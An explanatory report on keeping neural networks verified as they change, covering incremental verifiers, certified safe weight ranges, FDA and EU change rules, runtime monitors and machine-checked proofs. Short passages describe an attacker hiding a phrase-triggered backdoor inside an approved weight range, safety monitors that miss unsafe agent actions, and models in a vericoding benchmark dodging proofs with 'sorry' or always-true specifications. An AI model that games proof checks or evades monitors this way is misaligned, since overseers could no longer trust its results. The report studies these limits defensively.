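All three values are below 2.5, so three calculations prove the property again, whereas a new search would need five. The cases still cover every input because each neuron is either on or off, whatever its weights. With w = 1.3, the third case would give 2.6 and lead the verifier to the counterexample.

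A search that ends with m cases calculates 2m − 1 bounds, so starting the next search from those final cases avoids just under half of the calculations. IVAN can avoid more by pruning splits that barely helped. It scores each split by the smaller of the bound improvements in its two halves. If the score is too low, IVAN removes the split and keeps the later splits from only one side. In Ugare and colleagues' four-neuron example, searching from scratch requires nine bounds, reusing the final cases reduces this to five, and pruning reduces it to three.

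Pruning can also increase the verifier's work. In the small network's original search, splitting on the first neuron left the bound at 3 in one half, so the split scores zero. IVAN would remove it and begin by splitting only on the second neuron. With w = 1.1, the bound is 3.2 when that neuron is on, so the verifier still has to split on the first neuron and calculates four bounds instead of three. The result is still correct, because IVAN keeps splitting until it has either proved every case or found a counterexample.

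Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons. The main updates were quantizations, which store weights less precisely so that a network runs faster. They also tried changing every weight at random:

| Update | Speed compared with a new search, across the five networks |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 times |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
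| Random changes of 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 times |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 times |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 times |

IVAN's average speedup for the quantized classifiers was 2.4 times. The largest was 43 times, on a problem where pruning cut the tree of cases from 345 to 28. IVAN was slightly slower on easy problems, but these took little time. After random changes of 10%, it was slower than a new search on four of the five networks, because the old splits did not suit the new weights.

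The average speedup on quantized versions of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks was 3.8 times. The speedup matters less now that verifiers such as PyRAT can prove several of the standard properties from scratch in seconds.

### Networks that change while in use

Some robots adjust their networks as they work, so a verifier would have to check each new version before the robot used it. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, combine three ways of saving time. One is to divide the set of inputs into branches once and reuse that division after each update. If the share of inputs with a proof falls noticeably, the verifier divides the set again.

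The second is to replace each weight with a small range and calculate bounds that hold for the whole range. In the small network, the bounds of 2.1, 2.1 and 2.2 hold for every w from 1 to 1.1. If an update changes w from 1.02 to 1.05, the verifier therefore only has to check that w is still within the range. A wider range allows larger updates but gives weaker bounds. The third applies when only the last layer changes. The stored bounds for the earlier layers are still valid, so the verifier only has to recalculate the bounds for the last layer.

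Wei and Liu tried these methods on a network that predicts a person's movements, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and on an image classifier:

| Network and update | Average time from scratch | Average time with reuse | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement predictor, all layers | 11.55 seconds | 0.43 seconds | 27 times |
| Movement predictor, last layer only | 11.40 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 94 times |
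| Image classifier, all layers | 74.8 seconds | 7.8 seconds | 10 times |

The paper's figure of "up to 100×" therefore applies only to updates of the last layer. The updates were also tiny, with the movement predictor's weights changing by around 0.0005 per step.

The proofs for the movement predictor were also incomplete. Even when it started from scratch, the verifier proved the property for only about 94% of the input set. Reuse lowered this slightly, to just over 93% when all the layers changed. The robot would have no guarantee for the remaining inputs.

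### Searching for counterexamples first

One counterexample is enough to show that an update has broken a property, so the order in which a verifier examines cases can matter a great deal. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced Olive, a successor to IVAN. Olive uses the old proof to estimate which cases are most likely to contain a counterexample and examines those first. It favours cases in which the verifier has already fixed the state of many neurons but the bound still falls far short of a proof.

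Zhang and colleagues made 15 altered networks by pruning or quantizing five image classifiers, and posed 1,445 verification problems. IVAN's average speedups over ordinary branch and bound ranged from 1.6 to 3.6 times, while those of one version of Olive ranged from 1.7 to 36 times. Olive's advantage came almost entirely from problems with counterexamples. When the property held, Olive was about as fast as IVAN, because both tools had to examine every case.

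α,β-CROWN was usually little faster than ordinary branch and bound in these tests. The comparison may underrate it, since Zhang and colleagues list 60 virtual processors but no graphics processor to speed up its bound calculations. They also chose problems for which the old proof contained a considerable number of cases, usually 100 to 500, so there was plenty to reuse. An engineer with easier problems would probably save less.

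Large updates slowed incremental verification far more here than in IVAN's original tests. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. With 3% of weights pruned, both incremental tools were still faster than a new search on two classifiers of small colour photographs. At 7%, they took roughly 14 times as long as a new search on one classifier and eight times as long on the other. But on two smaller networks for handwritten digits, both tools were still faster at 12%, so no single percentage marks where reuse stops saving time. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of measuring similarity in advance to future work. Until someone solves it, an engineer could run an incremental search alongside a new one and stop both when either finishes. This would take at most twice the computation of the faster method alone.

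### Reuse on an unchanged network

Two studies from 2026 reuse proofs to answer many questions about the same network. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the verifier records combinations of neuron states that can't lead to a violation. It can then skip those combinations when it checks a smaller set of inputs or a weaker property, which made it up to 1.9 times as fast.

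These records don't carry over to new weights. In the small network with w = 1, no violation can occur when both neurons are on. With w = 1.3, the counterexample at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 has both neurons on. A verifier that reused the old record would skip this case and wrongly pass the network.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied stored layer bounds. If a new question's bounds after layer k fit inside a stored set, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. When this happens for a share ρ of the questions, the saving in a network with L layers is

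ρ(L − k)/L,

minus the cost of creating and searching the stored sets. For example, if half the questions match after the third of seven layers, the verifier saves 0.5 × 4/7, or 29%, before those costs.

On networks where almost no questions matched, an earlier reuse method ran at about 0.86 to 0.94 times the normal speed. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries a sample of 200 questions and stops using the stored sets if they are unlikely to save time. It was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier method on average. A similar trial run might help engineers decide whether to reuse an old proof after an update, but FastCert's tests didn't involve updates.

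### Errors from the old proof

An incremental verifier can carry over a mistake from an old proof, depending on what it recalculates. IVAN uses the old proof only to choose cases, then bounds each final case with the new weights. A mistake in the old bounds could lead to a poor choice of cases and slow the verification, but couldn't by itself cause a false pass. Cheng and Yan's method is similarly safe after a weight update if the verifier checks every layer again.

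A verifier that skips calculations by reusing earlier results can also reuse their errors. Suppose the average-pooling bug described earlier had produced a wrong range for an early layer, and developers then fixed the verifier and retrained only the network's last layer. If the fixed verifier reused the stored range, it would bring the old error into the new proof. Wei and Liu's ranges of weights carry the same risk, as does a check that covers only the first layers after the input set has grown.

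An engineer can reduce this risk by requiring a new proof certificate after each update, though checking every case would use up some of the time saved.

### Changes of architecture and larger models

These methods also need the old and new networks to have the same layers and neurons. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the earlier network as "architecture-same and parameter-similar". If developers add a layer, the stored sets and cases no longer match the network, and an engineer would have to work out which parts still apply.

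The networks in the IVAN and Olive experiments had fewer than 10,000 neurons. Reuse reduces the computation needed for a proof that is already feasible, but it can't produce the first proof for a network that is too large to verify, such as a modern language model.

For larger models, it is easier to prove how the weights have changed than how the outputs have changed. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within declared limits, such as a maximum total change or a maximum number of altered weights. A proof for GPT-2 took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and it did not reveal the model's weights. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a supplier had made only a small update, but a small change to the weights can cause a harmful change in behaviour. If the model's sensitivity to weight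 changes is known, a limit on those changes also limits how much the outputs can change, but this limit can be too loose to be useful.

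## Approving a range of changes in advance

Developers can prove in advance that every version of a system within a certain range has the required property, as with Wei and Liu's ranges of weights. They can then change the system within that range without running the verifier again, whereas incremental verification starts only once a new version exists. Advance proof suits systems that change too often for anyone to check each version, but the range may leave out the version the developers later want.

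### A safe range for the small network

The two-neuron network used earlier has four input weights, three equal to 1 and one equal to −1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

For inputs between −1 and 1, the verifier proved that y never exceeds 2, and the property requires y to stay below 2.5. Suppose retraining moves each input weight by at most δ:

1. No input is larger than 1 in size, so changing one weight by δ changes a neuron's sum by at most δ.
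2. Each neuron has two input weights, so its sum changes by at most 2δ.
3. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the neuron's output also changes by at most 2δ.
4. The network adds two neurons, so y changes by at most 4δ.

The new maximum is therefore at most 2 + 4δ, which is below 2.5 whenever δ is below 0.125. This calculation covers infinitely many versions, including ones nobody has trained yet.

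The limit can't be higher if it is the same for all four weights. At δ = 0.125, the weights could become 1.125, 1.125, 1.125 and −0.875, and the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 would then give exactly 2.5. But many safe versions lie outside the range. For example, raising both weights on x₁ to 1.2 gives a maximum of 2.4, although it changes each by 0.2.

A differently shaped range would include that update. The argument works whenever the four permitted changes add up to less than 0.5, so an engineer could allow 0.24 for each weight on x₁ and only 0.005 for each weight on x₂. This range would exclude all but very small changes to the weights on x₂, so the engineer has to guess which changes will be useful later.

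### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this idea to larger networks. They call a safe range of weights a locally invariant domain. Let θ be the list of a network's current weights, and let φ(θ, x, c) be its error on an input x whose correct answer is c, for instance 0 if the network is right and 1 if it is wrong. A connected set T that contains θ is a locally invariant domain if

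E[φ(θ′, x, c)] ≤ ε for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over all the cases in a task and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. If ε is 0.1, every version in T is right on at least 90% of cases. Unlike the property of the small network, this one limits an average, so a version in T can still be wrong on particular inputs.

A set containing only the current weights meets the definition but allows no updates, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest set they can find. Searching sets of every shape isn't feasible, so they use simple shapes. A box gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. A zonotope can also make the permitted change in one weight depend on the change in another. In the small network, raising one weight on x₁ by 0.4 is safe if the other falls by 0.4, because the maximum is then 2.4. Raising both by 0.4 is unsafe, because the maximum is then 2.8. A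 zonotope can include the safe combination and leave out the unsafe one, but any box that allows both weights to rise or fall by 0.4 includes both combinations.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the calculation for boxes:

1. Give every weight a range around its current value.
2. Run each test example through the network with interval arithmetic, using these ranges in place of the weights. This gives the lowest possible score for the right label and the highest possible score for every other label. It takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run.
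3. Adjust the ranges to increase size(T) + λ · (ε − worst-case error of T). The multiplier λ sets the penalty for too much error. It rises when the worst-case error is above ε and falls when it is below.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, then calculate the worst-case error of the final box and accept the box only if this is at most ε.

Alternating between updating the ranges and updating the penalty is called primal-dual optimization. Accuracy is hard to optimize because it jumps whenever an answer changes, so the search instead uses the probability the network gives to the right label. The final check uses the real accuracy, so it will reject a box that breaks the limit, but a poor search can still produce a box too small to be useful.

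During retraining, a program projects each proposed update into the box by moving any weight outside its range back to the nearest limit. If the small network's approved range is δ = 0.12 and a training step raises a weight from 1 to 1.3, the program sets it to 1.12. The guarantee holds for any training method and any data, even data chosen by an attacker, as long as the program projects every update. It doesn't ensure that the network will learn anything new.

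When a network learns several tasks in turn, the developers calculate a box for each task and keep only the overlap. Suppose the box for the first task allows a weight between 0.88 and 1.12, and the box for the second allows 1.02 to 1.18. The weight must then stay between 1.02 and 1.12. Every version in the overlap meets the limits for both tasks, but each new task can leave less room for the next.

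### From test examples to new cases

The interval calculation covers every version in the box, but only on the examples it used. To extend the result to new cases of the same kind, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require a margin. For error rates, the average worst-case error on N examples must be at most

ε − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

which gives a confidence of 1 − β. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. If every version in a box is right on at least 90% of 1,000 examples, the developers can therefore claim at least 86.1% accuracy on the task as a whole.

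The guarantee requires examples that are randomly sampled from the task and that did not influence the training or the choice of box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for held-out examples, but their pseudocode for learning several tasks uses the same dataset to train the network and to calculate the box. Developers who follow that pseudocode would need to check the finished box on fresh data before claiming the guarantee. A distribution shift would also undermine the guarantee.

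### How much the network can still learn

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which they split into five tasks of two digits each. In the hardest version, the network had to choose among all the digits it had been trained on so far, without being told which task an image came from. The method performed about as well as established ways of reducing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

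The drawback was clearest in a follow-up with two tasks, where an ordinary box left the network with only 20% accuracy on the second task. The search had mostly widened the ranges of weights that barely affected the output, because this made the box bigger at little risk. The weights that mattered for the second task could hardly change. The most useful boxes appeared early in the search, before the largest ones, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several boxes during the search and choose among them during retraining.

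Knowing something about the second task helped much more. When the researchers used examples from that task to decide which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5%, average accuracy on it rose to 73%. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Without such examples, the best average was 39%. Developers who can't predict what a system will need to learn may therefore get a valid guarantee but a system that barely improves.

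Keeping examples from earlier tasks also helped, because the program could use them to calculate a new box around the latest weights whenever the network got stuck. But each new box is a new approval, so this loses part of the benefit of approving the range once.

The experiments with larger models changed only a small part of each system. For colour photographs, the researchers trained an image network on the first task and then updated only its final classifier. For language, they trained a single layer to recognise hate speech using embeddings from existing models, including one from OpenAI, and then updated that layer on five other hate-speech datasets. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with unrestricted training, but the box guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the original dataset. An English sentiment classifier updated for other languages gave similar results.

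These results don't show that developers can retrain a whole language model within a useful box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen, because interval bounds loosen with depth. The guarantee for the hate-speech classifier also assumes that the embedding model stays the same. If the provider changes that model, the classifier receives different numbers for the same sentence, and the guarantee no longer applies.

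The extra computation was modest on small networks. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method, including 13 seconds to calculate the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

### Agents that learn a second task

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same method to agents that learn by trial and reward. In one test, an agent must cross a frozen lake, drawn as a grid, without falling into a hole. The guaranteed property is that the agent prefers a safe move in every square where some move could lead into a hole. The researchers could list all these squares, so their guarantee needs no margin for sampling error.

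They also needed a smooth condition that a computer could optimize. For a square with M safe moves, they required the combined probability of those moves to exceed M/(M + 1). At least one safe move must then have a probability above 1/(M + 1), while the unsafe moves together have less than that, so the agent's preferred move is safe. With three safe moves and one unsafe move, the safe moves need a combined probability above 75%.

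The agent first learned one map and then another with the holes in different places. The table shows averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid. Elastic weight consolidation is a common method that discourages changes to important weights but sets no hard limits.

| Retraining method | Dangerous squares with a safe move, old map | Trips without a fall, old map | Success on new map |
|---|---|---|---|
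| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Within the approved box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After unrestricted retraining, the agent chose badly in only 12% of the dangerous squares on the old map, but it fell on 90% of its trips. Even a low error rate can do great harm if the errors are on the agent's route.

In another test, an agent collected apples and avoided poisoned ones. Retraining within the box kept its moves safe on the old layout, but its score there fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The box guaranteed only that the agent would avoid the old poisoned apples, so it could still miss good apples or run into hazards in the new layout. On an eight-by-eight lake, the agent did slightly worse on the new map than with unrestricted training. Anisimov and colleagues restrict the method to worlds with a finite number of states.

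### Change control plans for medical devices

Regulators have developed their own ways of approving changes in advance. In the United States, significant changes to an AI medical device have traditionally required a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the maker carry out agreed changes without one. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application to market the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

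- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the maker plans.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will manage data, retrain the system, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA issued the current edition of this guidance, which isn't legally binding, in August 2025. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), makers should state whether changes will be automatic or manual, whether they will apply to all devices or only some, and how often they may occur. The protocol should set acceptance criteria in advance and include checks that the update hasn't worsened other aspects of performance. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

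Under a plan of this kind, the FDA approves a type of change and a test, whereas approving a box means approving the versions themselves. The maker still has to test each new version, but doesn't have to wait for the FDA to review it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that their method could meet a regulatory demand for updates to be shown in advance to be safe, but a real update shows that a maker can use a plan without such proof.

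Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized it in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the device's plan for changes approved in advance. The original version used only the scan. The new one adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the device uses the original version.

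The researchers, some of whom work for the maker, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified, out of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| False alarms, out of 217 other patients | 29 (13.4%) | 26 (12.0%) |

The improvement is small enough to be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. It required 95% confidence that neither the detection rate nor the rate of correctly clearing other patients had fallen by 10 or more percentage points. The 95% interval for the change in the detection rate ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the update passed easily.

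A margin of 10 points is generous when the original version finds only 41% of cases. If the new version had found three fewer patients instead of three more, the interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2 points, and the update would still have passed this comparison. It would probably have failed another requirement, that the detection rate be significantly above 30%. Finding 31 of 83 patients is a rate of 37%, but a device with a true rate of 30% would find at least that many about 9% of the time. Fixed minimums like this also prevent small losses from adding up to a large one over a series of updates.

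Testing every update on the same patients creates another risk. If a maker tries 20 inferior versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that no test patient was in the training data, which is necessary but doesn't solve this problem. A plan could limit the number of attempts or require new test patients after a certain number of updates.

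Change control plans were still uncommon in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 devices with such plans among the 168 AI devices authorized that year, or 17%, and more than half of the 28 were in radiology. In November 2024, Healthcare Dive reported an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, meaning one that learns by itself in use. At that point, makers could use the plans only to release planned updates.

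### European rules for systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Article 43.4* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after their release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the changes must also have been assessed at that time.

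The requirements don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't name the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but the exception has little practical effect until the requirements apply.

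The Act will generally apply to systems released before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Other providers therefore have a reason not to redesign an old system, even when a redesign would make it safer.

Aviation is stricter. The 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that developers train before approval and then freeze, so it offers no way to approve an aircraft system that keeps learning in flight. Most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to aviation, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules.

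### Who shows that the range contains no bad version

Approving a range in advance is only safe if someone has ruled out the bad versions in it. For a box of weights, the proof rules out only versions that violate the property it covers. Suppose a box guarantees 90% accuracy. One version in it could be wrong on every case from a group that makes up 5% of cases, as long as it is right on at least 94.7% of the others. An attacker who controls the retraining could look for a version that works normally except when a message contains a certain phrase. The projection would accept both versions. Developers could calculate a separate limit for each group they know about, but this would shrink the box, and they can't calculate one for a phrase that only the attacker knows.

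An FDA plan does not require anyone to show that the range is free of bad versions. Fibresolve's added network, for example, could have had weights that made it miss most cases of the disease. The protection comes from testing the finished version, and the quality of that test matters more than the description of the change. Fibresolve's test used 300 patients with established diagnoses, 95% of whom had undergone surgery to remove tissue. Testing the finished version can work for a device updated every year or two, but it would be much harder for one that learned every day, or separately in each hospital, because each version would need its own test.

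The EU's exception is for systems that keep learning, so it can't rely on a person testing every version. The provider has to describe the changes and have them assessed or, in some cases, assess them itself. Neither Article 43(4) nor the recital specifies what evidence is enough. A description such as "the system will adapt to local patients and its accuracy will stay above 90%" states a goal without showing that the learning process will meet it. For a small classifier, a certified box could provide that evidence. For a system too large for a useful box, the provider could freeze most of the weights, or have a program test each new version and restore the previous one if the new one fails. The assessment would then have to cover that program too, including which failures it could miss.

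## Checks made while the system runs

If a separate program checks a system's inputs, actions or outputs as they occur, developers can change the system without having every version certified, provided the checking program still works on the new version. A monitor looks for signs of trouble and raises an alarm or hands control to a fallback. For example, it might warn that a car's camera images look unlike the images the system was trained on. An output check tests each finished result against a fixed requirement and releases only those that pass. For example, it might multiply two claimed factors to see whether they give the original number.

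### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data, so many monitors measure how unfamiliar an input is. A common method turns the input into a list of numbers describing its features, measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and raises an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers might set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary inputs trigger the alarm.

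A classifier may correctly label an unfamiliar input, such as a dog in a raincoat, which makes the alarm false. The classifier may also fail on a familiar input, as the three-neuron network would at x = 0.5 if its training inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Retraining a network can also affect a monitor that takes its features from that network, because the features change and engineers have to set the monitor's threshold again. A monitor that measures the physical world avoids this problem. For example, the proof about the car in a crosswind assumes a limit on how fast the wind changes. A wind gauge could warn when the wind changes faster than that, whichever network is steering.

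### Why most alarms can be false

When failures are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 cases, the monitor catches 95% of failures, and 1% of good cases raise an alarm. In a million cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

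Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. For a failure rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of real alarms is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Catching every failure would raise the share only to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

The monitor may still be worth having, depending on what an alarm triggers. If it sends the case to a slower but reliable backup, about 1% of cases take longer and the number of failures falls from 100 to 5. If a person has to spend five minutes on each alarm, the reviews take 841 hours, and a reviewer who sees 105 false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. If an update raises the system's failure rate to one in 100 cases, about half the alarms will be real, assuming that the monitor recognises the new failures as reliably as the old ones.

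Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, measured both kinds of error for a program that compares the claims in a language model's answer with the documents the model retrieved. Many such programs count only supporting evidence. In one illustration, a clinical tool gives a recommendation a support score of 95%, although the drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for it. Koomullil's program also counts contradicting evidence and blocks an answer when there is too much of it. Like an output check, the program releases or blocks each answer, but it relies on fallible judgements about what a text supports, so it has false alarms, as a monitor does.

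On questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset, the program caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted but wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. If one answer in 100 contained a contradiction, about 14% of the program's blocks would be justified. If one in 10,000 did, 0.16% would be. Naturally occurring contradictions may be harder to catch than inserted ones. Koomullil also revised the experiment's hypotheses over several versions before the reported run.

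In a second experiment, a program allowed an agent's actions on files only if they met written conditions. It blocked 67% of inserted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns, but Koomullil had aimed for 95%. It didn't block any legitimate deletions. The records of the missed actions showed which conditions the rules lacked, so the fix was clearer than it would be for a network that had failed to raise an alarm.

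### Verified fallback controllers

Engineers can let an unverified network control a physical system and keep a simple, verified controller as a backup. The main difficulty is deciding when to switch. The monitor that triggers the switch should do so while the backup can still keep the system safe, because the backup may be unable to save a system already in danger.

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle, with full braking as the fallback. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the greatest acceleration the network can command, b the deceleration under braking and τ the time between checks. The monitor lets the network act for one more step only if

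d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the furthest the car could travel during the step, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 5 and τ = 0.1, the total is about 42.8 metres. The monitor applies the brakes below that distance. Above it, the network may do anything for the next tenth of a second, because the car could still stop afterwards.

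This argument depends on nothing about the network except its maximum acceleration, so it holds for every version, including one that an attacker has retrained. It also depends on how hard the car can brake. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5, the car needs 80 metres to stop from the same speed and hits the obstacle. The distance sensor must also be accurate, and the monitor must run on time.

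The guarantee covers only collisions with the obstacle. A badly retrained network could make the car brake constantly, which would satisfy the guarantee but make the car useless. Some systems also have no simple safe action. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a chatbot that refuses to answer may do harm if the user needs urgent help.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a set of possible answers to each prediction and controls how often the right answer falls outside it. Suppose a model predicts delivery times and its owners want the range to be wrong at most 10% of the time. They can proceed as follows:

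1. Collect 99 past deliveries that played no part in training the model.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error on each one and sort the errors.
3. Take the 90th smallest, say 12 minutes.
4. Give every new prediction a range of 12 minutes either way.

If the old deliveries and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. In general, with n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the owners use the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the new range contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α.

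The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model produces wide ranges. The probability is an average over possible sets of past cases and new cases. If one delivery in nine is rural, the ranges could be right for 95% of city deliveries and only 50% of rural ones, and still be right 90% of the time overall.

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Adaptive conformal prediction responds by changing its target after every case. Let αₜ be the miss rate it aims for at step t, and let eₜ be 1 if the range missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The next target is

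αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the target, which tends to widen the next range, and a hit raises it slightly. If the target falls to zero or below, the method includes every possible answer. If it reaches one or above, the method includes none. These rules keep the target between −γ and 1 + γ, so the misses can't drift far from their intended total. After T cases,

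|(e₁ + … + e_T)/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

The bound holds with certainty for any sequence of cases, even if the inputs shift or the developers replace the model halfway through. With α and α₁ at 0.1 and γ at 0.01, the observed miss rate over 10,000 cases must be within 0.91 percentage points of 10%. Over 1,000 cases the margin is 9.1 points, so the miss rate could be as high as 19.1%.

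The bound limits only the long-run average rate of misses. A method that listed every possible answer for nine predictions and none for the tenth would satisfy it but be useless. A method in real use could make most of its misses during a single storm. The method also needs the right answer after each prediction. A delivery company can supply this because it learns when each parcel arrived, but a chatbot's developer seldom finds out whether a piece of advice was right.

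### Proofs checked by machine

When the output is itself a mathematical proof, a program can check it completely. In Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of Lean's logic and from earlier definitions and theorems. As with proof certificates for network verifiers, it doesn't matter how the proof was found, so developers can replace the model that writes the proofs without testing the kernel again. If the new model is worse at mathematics, the kernel will accept fewer proofs.

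On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge made the proof with Claude. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, it came as about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. People could not have refereed a paper of that length overnight, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day after four checks:

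1. The formal statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

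The fourth check used several programs because a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition. An independent checker, nanoda, did check that part, but a week-old version accepted the same proof because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developer had copied that part of the kernel's design. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

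Since October, Lean has come with con-leche, a proof checker that has itself been proved never to accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under close supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). A faulty compiler could still make con-leche give wrong results, so a second version, con-ron, implements the same algorithm in another programming language. Both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann con leche*, the checkers' developer, Breitner (2026), reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

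### Vericoding

Programs can also come with proofs. In vericoding, a language model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested nine models in September 2025 on tasks in three languages. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure.

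| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in much of the proof, while Lean leaves more of it to the model. The researchers also used a script to reject answers that avoided the required proof, for example by using Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a proof as unfinished but lets the file compile, or by replacing the specification with one that is always true.

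Scores in Lean have risen quickly. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean tasks. With reasoning off and five attempts, it solved 24.6%, close to the 22.5% GPT-5 solved on the same tasks in 2025. With reasoning, a search tool for Mathlib and a memory of its earlier attempts, it solved 60.3% in ten calls and 95.0% in 50. Most of the improvement over GPT-5 therefore came from how Yao ran the model.

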